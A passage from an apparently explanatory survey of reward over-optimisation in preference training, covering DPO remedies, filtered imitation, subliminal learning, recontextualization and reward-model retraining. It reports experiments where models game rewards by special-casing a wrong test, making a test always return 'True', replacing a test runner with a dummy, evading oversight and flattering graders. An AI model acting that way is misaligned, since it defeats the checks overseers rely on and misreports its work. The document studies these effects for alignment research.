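With 45% of the labels reversed, the pairs contain almost no information. Offline DPO stayed close to its starting quality, while iterative DPO made the policy much worse, which partly supports the safety case for fixed data. But iterative DPO had already fallen to 24.4% after its first round, when all its samples came from the starting policy and training had not yet fed anything back to the grader. Most of the damage came from training on the responses that a bad preference model scored highest and lowest among several. A developer could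 use the same selection method on a dataset generated and scored entirely in advance.

### Remedies that keep the data fixed

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, traced part of the problem to a penalty that fades during training. Near the start, where h is small, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8.

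The second term rewards a larger margin and the third limits it. If the pairs come from the current policy, the third term pulls the policy back in the same direction as a KL penalty would, but if they come from the starting policy, it does so only while the two policies are close. After that, it still restrains the policy on the old responses but has little effect on the new ones the policy has begun to produce.

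Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight,

w = [π(a)/π₀(a)] × [π(b)/π₀(b)],

with an upper limit to keep a few pairs from dominating. The weight estimates what the loss would have been on fresh samples. If training has made both summaries a tenth as likely as they were, the weight is 0.01 and the pair has almost no further influence. This interrupts the process in which both summaries in a pair keep losing probability. The weights fell during training, so the method worked much like early stopping, and in the summarisation runs it settled at about 30 nats.

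Nguyen and colleagues tested the weighted version with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In summarisation with β = 0.01, it kept improving or levelled off over two epochs, while most other methods, including DPO with an added imitation loss, peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to those in the dataset 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. But the weights can only correct for responses that appear in the data. If the policy moves to responses the starting policy never produced, the method stops updating it on the old pairs but has no information about the new responses.

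Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty itself is too weak. They replace log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π₀(y). This adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a response becomes far more likely than it was under π₀. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL penalty lets the best policy multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). The extra term lowers that limit to about 1 + R/β.

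The chi-squared term would make the second section's one-in-a-million exploit only about 12 times as likely, whereas under a KL penalty the exploit took more than half of the total probability. Adding the term gives a direct preference method something like the cap that comes with keeping a fixed fraction of samples.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the data may not show which of two rare responses is good. A common response has a starting probability of 50% and a true reward of 0.5. The two rare responses have a starting probability of 0.05% each, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. All remaining responses have a reward of 0. In about 14% of datasets of 1,000 pairs, neither rare response appears. The data then fit either one being the good response, so the trained model may favour the wrong one. If it does, and β = 0.05, DPO's solution gives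 the worthless response a probability of 96%, and the average true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The chi-squared version gives that response 0.5% and raises the average reward to 0.50, because most of the probability goes to the common response, which the data cover. In this example DPO also makes every response in the dataset less likely, which matches what Tang and colleagues saw in real models.

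A larger β would protect DPO from this error, but it would also prevent most of the improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, while DPO may need data that cover every policy it could reach. They conclude that over-optimisation on fixed pairs is caused partly by the algorithm, not only by a shortage of data. Their guarantee assumes that the responses came from the starting policy, that the model can represent the best solution and that rewards are bounded. It also depends on a good choice of β, and they know of no way to find the best value from the data. They show that adding an imitation loss to DPO does not give the same guarantee for realistic language models.

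In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation test, the chi-squared method was the only earlier remedy that avoided over-optimisation at β = 0.01, but in dialogue its win rate of 67.2% was below DPO's.

The assumption about the source of the responses is often false. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot inspect. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO, a method that does not need those probabilities. It splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and, on each one, trains a small add-on to the same model with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. A response's final probability depends on the lowest probability that any of the trained versions gives it, after an adjustment for scale. If two versions give a strange answer a probability of 20% and the third gives it 0.1%, the answer remains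 rare. Sampling takes longer when the versions disagree. PEPO improved on DPO with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion, but its formal guarantee covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses.

These results extend the evidence to larger models, but they compare remedies against DPO. None of these later papers repeats Tang and colleagues' full set of tests at 34 billion parameters or above, so it is unclear how much of the gap between fixed and fresh samples remains in current models.

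The remedies also do not correct a systematic flaw in the labels. Huang and colleagues' proof defines the true reward as whatever generated the recorded preferences. If the people who compared the summaries favoured padded ones, a policy that pads its summaries can fully satisfy the guarantee. PEPO has the same limitation, since every subset of the pairs would contain the preference for length and all the trained versions would agree on it.

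## Does removing bad samples keep reward hacking out of the trained model?

Generating data separately from training gives developers time to find and delete hacks. A model that exactly imitated the remaining samples would never hack, but real networks imitate imperfectly, and experiments since 2025 have found ways that hacking can persist even after every visible hack is removed.

### Honest solutions that taught hacking

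In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave a model programming problems with a few tests, one of them wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a program can pass every test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. Their procedure had three steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that told it to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. A language-model judge classed 28% of the solutions as hacks.
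2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept one that was not a hack, and removed any hacks the judge had missed. This left 146 samples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these samples without the system prompt.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers instead kept the system prompt during training, the same kind of honest samples made the model hack less.

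Each sample contained written reasoning followed by a program, and the filter checked only the program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one sample, it considered adding a condition to work around the incorrect test before it wrote an honest function. Training without the system prompt taught the model to reason this way without being prompted to.

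A commenter on the post suggested that a model's reasoning may change more easily than its final answers. Suppose 10% of a model's responses dwell on the tests, and 50% of those end in a hack, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall hack rate is about 7%. If training raises the share that dwell on the tests to 40% and lowers the hack rate among them to 35%, the overall rate rises to about 15%, even though no training sample ended in a hack.

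The same changes can reduce hacking in a model that already hacks often. If 90% of its responses focus on the tests and 80% of those are hacks, training can add little test-focused reasoning, so the honest endings have the larger effect. When Azarbal and her co-authors trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's samples, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. In every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

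### Objections to the experiment

One commenter doubted that the data were free of hacks, because a language model had judged the samples. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough, at 146 samples, to read many by hand. She had also searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and had removed two or three hacks that the judge missed. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where they knew in advance which option was the hack, so they needed no judge.

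Another possibility was that the filter had mostly left problems that are hard to hack. On such problems, talking about the tests may be as close as a model gets to hacking, so the data would still favour such talk. The researchers replied that they drew ten solutions per problem, so they could often keep an honest one even where hacks were common. This makes the explanation less likely, though the filter would still have dropped any problem whose ten solutions were all hacks.

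The change of prompt is also unusual. Training a model without the prompt used to generate its data is an established way to make it behave as if the prompt were still there. Some transfer was therefore expected, but it was surprising that the transfer persisted after filtering. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. They are more broadly concerned that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could have a similar effect, however well the grader detects hacks.

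The researchers' most striking comparison changed both the training samples and the system prompt. Training on honest samples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks, which kept the prompt. With the prompt present, the model could learn to hack only when told to. When the researchers removed the prompt in both cases, training on hacks produced the most hacking. Filtering therefore reduced hacking, but not enough to offset the effect of removing the prompt.

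Several commenters asked what would happen if the model were trained on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and one expected most of the effect to disappear. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. The reasoning is the most likely source of the effect, but that hasn't been proven because no one has run the test yet.

### When the filter uses the flawed score

Developers usually filter samples with the same proxy reward that they train on, so any hack that earns this reward passes the filter. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward checks the answer against the original problem. The model can edit both files,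 so it can earn the proxy reward by changing the target or by making the test always return "True".

The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it could not find an answer, and about 1.2% of the kept solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the whole set and then trained them with GRPO on the proxy reward.

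Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to hack during GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B also learned to hack. Their hack rates were near zero at the start of GRPO, peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Hack rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked.

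A test just after the imitation stage would have found almost no hacking, although the models had already learned enough about hacking for GRPO to amplify it. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits spread sooner when the starting policy produces them more often. Imitation also affected which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose imitation data included o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned its hack through GRPO alone, changed the target.

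In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the dataset at 2,000 samples and varied the share of hacks. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With 10% or 20% hacks, both reached roughly 45% to 52%. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three shares, but more slowly with 5%. These small models seem to need more contamination than the larger ones did.

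The hacking also spread to the HumanEval programming benchmark, where the models could see some of the tests. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded the expected answers rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after both stages. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after imitation to 17% after GRPO. These figures depend on a language-model judge whose agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

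When Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward to delete every hack before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate stayed near zero throughout GRPO. Its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of all the remedies they tried. The result probably differs from the GPT-4o-mini experiment because of the generation prompt. Nothing had encouraged o4-mini to hack, so its honest solutions would have contained less reasoning about how to cheat.

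Removing bad samples requires a better grader than the proxy, but the grader can be slow because it runs only once, on a fixed set of samples. Even a reviewer who read 300 random samples would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one hack. The main online alternative, a penalty for tampering with the files, required a detector that ran throughout training. The penalty kept hacking below 20% and let the true reward keep improving.

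Contaminated demonstrations do less damage in some other methods. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game, with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations. Training on the proxy reward alone soon led to hacking. Adding a learned adversarial reward, which favours outputs that resemble the demonstrations, produced very little hacking and nearly matched training on the true reward. Most of the demonstrations contained no hacks, so rewarding resemblance to them discouraged the exploit.

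### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer can delete a hack, or reasoning about hacks, only if it is visible. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every output that contains anything but numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction, and afterwards names cats as its favourite animal more often.

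The proposed explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the trait corresponds to a small change Δ in the teacher's weights. On any set of prompts, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step toward the teacher's outputs, using squared error and a step size η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is

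Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Learning to match the teacher on any prompts, including lists of numbers, therefore tends to move the student toward the trait. If the student starts from different weights, the same Δ need not correspond to the same trait, and the argument fails.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) found that shared starting weights are not required but matter a great deal. Its controls were students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order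 of their training data, 19% did. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and 0.8 when they differed.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in larger models. It depended on the size of the LoRA, a small add-on they trained in place of the full weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo did see transfer when they trained all the weights of their much smaller model, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA.

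Training on number sequences can also transmit a tendency to hack. *Beyond Owls* (2026) steered a Qwen3.6-27B model until it tried to cheat in nearly every episode of a set of games, then trained three unsteered copies on its answers to 136,000 prompts about number sequences. The copies ended with hack rates of 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0%, each a significant increase. But they learned from the steered model's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the sampled text that filtered imitation uses.

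In one round of filtered imitation, the teacher and the student are the same model, with identical starting weights. If they also work under the same prompt, the teacher has no extra trait to pass on. They differ when the prompt changes, as in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. The effect there was strongest in the model that generated the data, so subliminal learning may have contributed. But the effect also transferred to other models, which suggests that subliminal learning was not the only cause.

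Expert iteration that restarts from the original weights every round, as STaR does, also creates such a difference. If the latest policy has learned to hack, it acts as a teacher for a student that starts from the same weights it did, and filtering out all the visible hacks might not remove the tendency. The theory predicts this, but these experiments did not test it on hacking. The related paper *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through chains of models trained on one another's outputs and found that when a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

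Filtering can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models deliberately trained to be misaligned and fine-tuned them on their own responses, selected by an independent reward model. Misalignment rose in some models and fell in others, which is a reason to test general behaviour as well as task performance after filtered imitation.

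### Changing the prompt to reduce hacking

If generating responses under a prompt that encourages hacking and then training on them under a neutral prompt increases hacking, the opposite change might reduce it. Azarbal, Gillioz and seven co-authors tested this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, released in 2025 and presented at ICML in 2026. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The researchers score these responses with the usual flawed reward, then replace the prompt with one that permits or requests the misbehaviour before updating the model, so it learns to behave well even when it has permission not to.

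Suppose a policy hacks in 2% of responses when told not to, 10% under a neutral prompt and 30% when told to hack, and selection with a flawed reward doubles the share of hacks. In ordinary filtered imitation under the neutral prompt, an exact imitator's hack rate rises from 10% to 20%. Recontextualization generates samples under the prompt that forbids hacking, so 4% of the kept samples are hacks. Training on them under the prompt that tells the model to hack lowers the hack rate under that prompt from 30% to 4%. The training objective does not determine the hack rate under the neutral prompt, but the hope is that the reduction will generalise to it.

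Using a more permissive prompt for training than for generation reduced reward hacking in several experiments with filtered imitation. In one, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each task, and a judge picked the best by an easily gamed standard, such as the use of certain keywords. Fine-tuning on these responses increased gaming whenever the generation and training prompts were the same, even if both discouraged it. Gaming decreased when the training prompt was more permissive. A general invitation to overfit the evaluation criteria worked better than a description of the specific exploit, so developers may not need to predict exactly how a model will hack.

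Recontextualization also reduced special-casing on programming problems with an incorrect test. In a third experiment, three rounds of expert iteration trained a Qwen3-8B base model on a reward that favoured both quality and flattery. Recontextualization limited flattery and kept quality on held-out prompts about the same as with ordinary training.

The evidence from online training is harder to interpret. In an early version of the work, researchers used GRPO to train a model on a reward that missed many lies, and recontextualization reduced deception. They later found that changing the prompt had pushed many samples outside GRPO's clipping range, where they contributed nothing to the update. Random prompts gave comparable results in this set-up, so the benefit may have come from weaker training. The researchers have since recommended a different way of calculating the update.

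Recontextualization does slightly worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a lie detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training lowered deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization lowered it to 6.0%. Recontextualization also made models somewhat worse at following instructions, which is unsurprising because it trains them on responses that don't do what the prompt asks.

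Both prompt changes are possible whenever samples are generated before the model trains on them, which is true even in online training. A change increases or reduces hacking depending on whether the generation prompt or the training prompt is more permissive. An auditor who sees only the filtered samples could not tell the two changes apart, so a dataset's records need to include both prompts.

### Do imitated hacks spread more widely than discovered ones?

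Filtered imitation could be worse than reinforcement learning in one respect, if hacks a model copies change its general behaviour more than hacks it discovers. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training, such as learning to write insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

The clearest evidence for a difference comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of programming environments with exploitable rewards, without telling the models that exploits existed. Both models learned to hack, and both also hacked more often in some new environments. One exploit replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But the training caused essentially no change on tests for sabotage,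 cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour. Training the same two models to imitate insecure code did make them broadly misaligned.

The imitation data came from a different task and source, so the training method was not the only difference. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak or too focused on programming. They suggest that the models learned separate tricks instead of a general disposition to cheat.

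Other experiments did find broader misalignment after reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that hacks learned this way increased misalignment in two settings, with four or five runs in each. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports less consistent results with open models. In both projects, the models first learned about hacking from prompts or synthetic documents. Yudelson and Ivanov think this may link hacking to a malicious character, which would explain why their own uninformed models did not change. A commenter on their post mentioned several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, so the published results may overstate how often it happens.

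Training a model to imitate minor hacks can also increase more serious hacking. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a post on GPT-4.1 models, fine-tuning on hacks that did minor harm raised successful hacking on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%. When none of the fine-tuning tasks had oversight, hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which would make transfer easier.

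The choice of model may matter as much as the training method. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used the others significantly more often, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. EleutherAI also had trouble producing hacking through reinforcement learning, perhaps because it started with Qwen 3.

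The evidence that hacks spread more widely when a model imitates them than when it discovers them through reinforcement learning is only suggestive. None of these studies trained a model by reinforcement learning and then had a second copy of the starting model imitate the hacks it discovered, which would isolate the effect of the training method. The evidence also comes mostly from imitation of data that another model or a person wrote. Filtered imitation uses the policy's own samples, and training on these may change its general behaviour less.

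## How quickly does a reward model go stale, and does retraining it help?

A reward model goes stale as the policy's outputs move away from the outputs the reward model was trained on. How quickly this happens depends on the training procedure.

In filtered imitation, the reward model is only slightly stale when it scores samples, provided that its training pairs came from the starting policy. Very high scores on rare samples can still be errors, since few training pairs cover such samples.

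A reward model's staleness grows once per round under expert iteration and with every update in a PPO run. If each round of expert iteration keeps the best of ten responses and the policy learns to imitate them exactly, the best-of-n formula in the third section implies that the first four rounds score samples from policies 0, 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 nats from the starting policy.

### Why more labels on old outputs do not help

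*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model generally starts to go stale at the first policy update, and that adding more old labels can't fix this. Suppose the quality of a summary rises with length up to 150 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line between length and score. If every labelled summary has fewer than 150 words, the best line slopes upward, and a million more such labels would only make the estimate of that slope more precise. But for a policy that writes 300-word summaries, the best line slopes downward.

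The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could, unlimited labels would solve the problem for all outputs the data cover.

### How soon does the damage appear?

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) used GRPO to train small models on mathematics problems. In one set of runs, a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter reward model judged each answer using a reference answer. Around step 120, accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52%, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum. The average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on five benchmarks fell from 38.5% before training to 24.8% after.

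This reward model was about 89% accurate on a benchmark for answer checkers. Because its weights never changed, its accuracy on that benchmark stayed the same while the policy exploited it. A fixed test set therefore can't detect staleness, and developers have to check the reward model's scores on the current policy's outputs. Tang and colleagues did so and found that their proxy became less accurate as the online policy changed.

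The decline can look different in open-ended tasks. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model for clinical counselling against a frozen reward model, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% within 200 steps. In creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

These experiments don't establish how many training steps a reward model stays useful for in general, because that depends on the learning rate, the KL penalty, the size of the reward model and how common its exploits are at the start.

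### From continuous labelling to regular refreshes

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) compared reward models trained on labels collected once with reward models that kept receiving new labels. The policy was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and people chose the best of four responses to each prompt. PPO generated fresh samples in both cases, so the only difference was how up to date the reward model was.

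With continuous collection, people judged new samples throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. They scheduled three quarters of the additional labels for the first half of training. If the labellers fell behind, training paused. Each retraining started from the original language model and used all the labels collected so far.

Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with a retrained reward model to policies trained with a fixed one. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with the retrained reward model 71% of the time. The policy with the fixed reward model often wrote inaccurate summaries. Retraining made almost no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a text with positive sentiment and continuing it with vivid description. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data.

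Later projects retrained the reward model between complete training runs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports that Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable at high scores, where it had little data. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Bai and colleagues restarted the policy from the same supervised model in every round.

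### What should k reward models achieve?

Gao and colleagues used their law for PPO to estimate the benefit of refreshing. With one frozen reward model, the gold reward at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Now divide the same distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same law, it adds

(d/k)[α − β log(d/k)].

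Since log(d/k) = log d − log k, adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing therefore adds βd log k. The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances sum to d. The second assumption is plausible for PPO without a KL penalty, where d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

With illustrative values of α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, a single reward model gives a true reward of 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.30), or about 5.4. Using four reward models adds 0.2 × 10 × log 4, or about 2.8, for a total of about 8.2. Each doubling of k adds another 1.4.

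The formula also implies that true reward peaks at k times the distance and reaches k times the height. This can't hold for arbitrarily short rounds, because the predicted reward would grow without limit. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round, and they left finding that distance and testing the assumptions to later work.

### Errors that refreshing leaves in place

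Retraining the reward model does not change the α term. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to noise that affects the reward model even on familiar outputs. If half of every apparent gain is noise, as in the third section's equal-variance example, a new reward model of the same quality will have the same problem in every round.

Retraining a reward model on new labels also doesn't correct problems with the labels themselves. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written references, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers apparently treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Retraining on new labels from the same people would have rewarded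 copying again.

Labellers also judge responses to one prompt at a time, so they have little reason to object to a counselling reply that opens with "Okay". One such reply is harmless, and the fault is visible only across many conversations.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf and colleagues tested repeatedly retraining the reward model with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled each pair with a preference. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used eight random seeds for nearly every configuration.

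Refreshing the reward model helped considerably. In the first round, the gold reward became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, when each run had restarted from the supervised model, it stayed positive at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after putting both on the same scale. The distributions came closer as the restarted policy approached the outputs in the proxy's training data, and moved apart again when the policy went beyond them. This happened in every round but fastest in the first, so each retrained reward model also went stale, though more slowly than the original.

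The researchers tried three ways of using the preference data, and pooling the pairs from every round worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 pairs, or on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, gave smaller gains. Pooling probably did better partly because it provided more data, since the fourth proxy learned from 4,000 pairs. The extra data may have mattered more than usual here, because Gao and colleagues' reward models learned little from 1,000 pairs.

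Training against a fourth-round proxy fitted only to the newest pairs produced a much better policy than training against the first-round proxy, even though the later proxy had no more data, so the amount of data can't explain all of the improvement. This comparison isolates the value of fresh outputs fairly well, although the newest-pairs configuration is the only one with just four seeds.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows why a small batch can mislead a reward model. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have a true reward of 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the good response and the first bad one, but only one between the good response and the second bad one. The second bad response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, minimizing the standard loss pushes its score infinitely far above the good response's.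 With five comparisons, its chance of winning them all is only about 0.1%. Pooling data across rounds helps if responses similar to the rare one turn up in several of them.

### Should the policy start again too?

The policy's starting point mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then, its responses had also become less varied, so PPO had fewer alternatives to reinforce.

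A compromise was to start each round with weights partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. This improved average results from round to round, especially with the larger proxy, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover. Better scores after retraining the reward model therefore don't guarantee that a policy will unlearn an exploit.

Restarting had more effect in Wolf and colleagues' experiment than in STaR, where the new model still imitates the latest policy's samples. In the experiment, the old policy's outputs influenced the new one only as labelled comparisons used to train the reward model. If the labels marked an exploit as bad, they discouraged the new policy from using it.

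All of these models were small, and the gold model gave perfectly consistent labels, unlike human labellers. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with their own labellers' four-way choices 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on sentiment, where guessing would give 25%.

### Updating the evaluator during training

Several recent methods update the reward model without waiting for a new round of human labels. Cooper updates it at every policy step. For each problem, a rule-based checker picks a correct answer from the policy's new samples. A language model then rewrites that answer to end in a wrong result, and the reward model learns to score the original higher. The checker misses 37% of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepts are correct, so it is a good source of positive examples.

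With these updates, the Llama model reached 42.7%, after falling to 24.8% with the frozen reward model. The training reward stayed near 0.5 instead of jumping to 1. But training on the checker alone reached 42.2%, so most of the protection could have come from the checker. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on having a checker, which doesn't exist for tasks like summarisation.

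Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. The weights use the same ratio of probabilities that Nguyen and colleagues applied to DPO. In summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO won 62.9% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and Ackermann's method won 73.6% after three stages.

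However, the method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate test with one seed, ordinary PPO won 59.6%, moving the reference point alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came without a new reward model. The reweighting was also very weak, because the method raises the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. Even a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely would get only about 10% more weight.

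Retraining more often made the results worse. Retraining after every 100,000 samples beat retraining after every 50,000 or 25,000, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues' formula would suggest. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because PPO's value network, which estimates expected scores, restarts with each new reward model and is inaccurate at first. The formula also assumes that new outputs get new labels, which this method does not collect.

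*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) treats the policy's newest responses as a new domain and keeps adapting the reward model to them during PPO. The paper reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation set.

The results from Baldo and colleagues are less encouraging. After finding 20 undesirable patterns in their counselling model's replies, they built about 15,000 pairs, each with one reply that had none of these patterns and one that had at least one. They trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 pairs. A new policy exploited this reward model too, mostly in different ways. The policy's reward kept rising while its score on the external benchmark rose and then fell. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

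The researchers retrained the reward model only once, on new pairs that did not come from fresh human judgements. They chose each preferred reply partly because the old reward model had scored it in the top quarter, so the new model could inherit flaws that nobody had listed. The experiment shows that patching known exploits is not enough, but it doesn't rule out larger gains from new human labels.

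The penalties added during training did better, but they worked only on problems that had already appeared. Until a penalty for opening with "Okay" took effect, the share of replies that began that way grew just as it had without penalties.

### When the evaluator learns from the policy it judges

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when an evaluator learns from the policy's outputs, the two may settle into a new and less visible form of reward hacking. This could happen in one way through the preference loss in the first section, which depends only on the difference between two responses' scores and is therefore unaffected by any feature the responses share.

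Suppose 95% of the summariser's outputs contain padding. Both summaries are padded in about 90% of random pairs, and only 9.5% of pairs contain one padded and one unpadded summary. Once every summary is padded, new labels contain no information about whether padding is good. The reward model can then fit all the newest comparisons while still overrating padding, so policy training does not discourage it. Pooling old and new comparisons reduces this danger because the older pairs include unpadded summaries.

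Wolf and colleagues discuss whether repeated rounds of retraining would eventually settle. They call a reward model stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on the results would produce the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees that such rounds converge quickly, but only if small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs, and PPO does not generally satisfy this condition. Even a stable reward model could be unsafe, because retraining in the padding example could return the same flawed model every time.

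The source of the labels matters for the same reason. Labels from people or rule-based checkers can contradict the reward model. If the labels come from the reward model itself, or from a model with similar biases, retraining can reinforce the error.

Comparing new outputs with those of an earlier policy is one way to supply the missing contrast. Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two responses from the original model beside two from the current policy. They used the labellers' judgements to measure progress and could then add them to the reward model's training data.

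In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a human-written reward from preferences between a trusted reference policy and the policy that maximises the current reward. They try to leave the written reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, they favour lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one.

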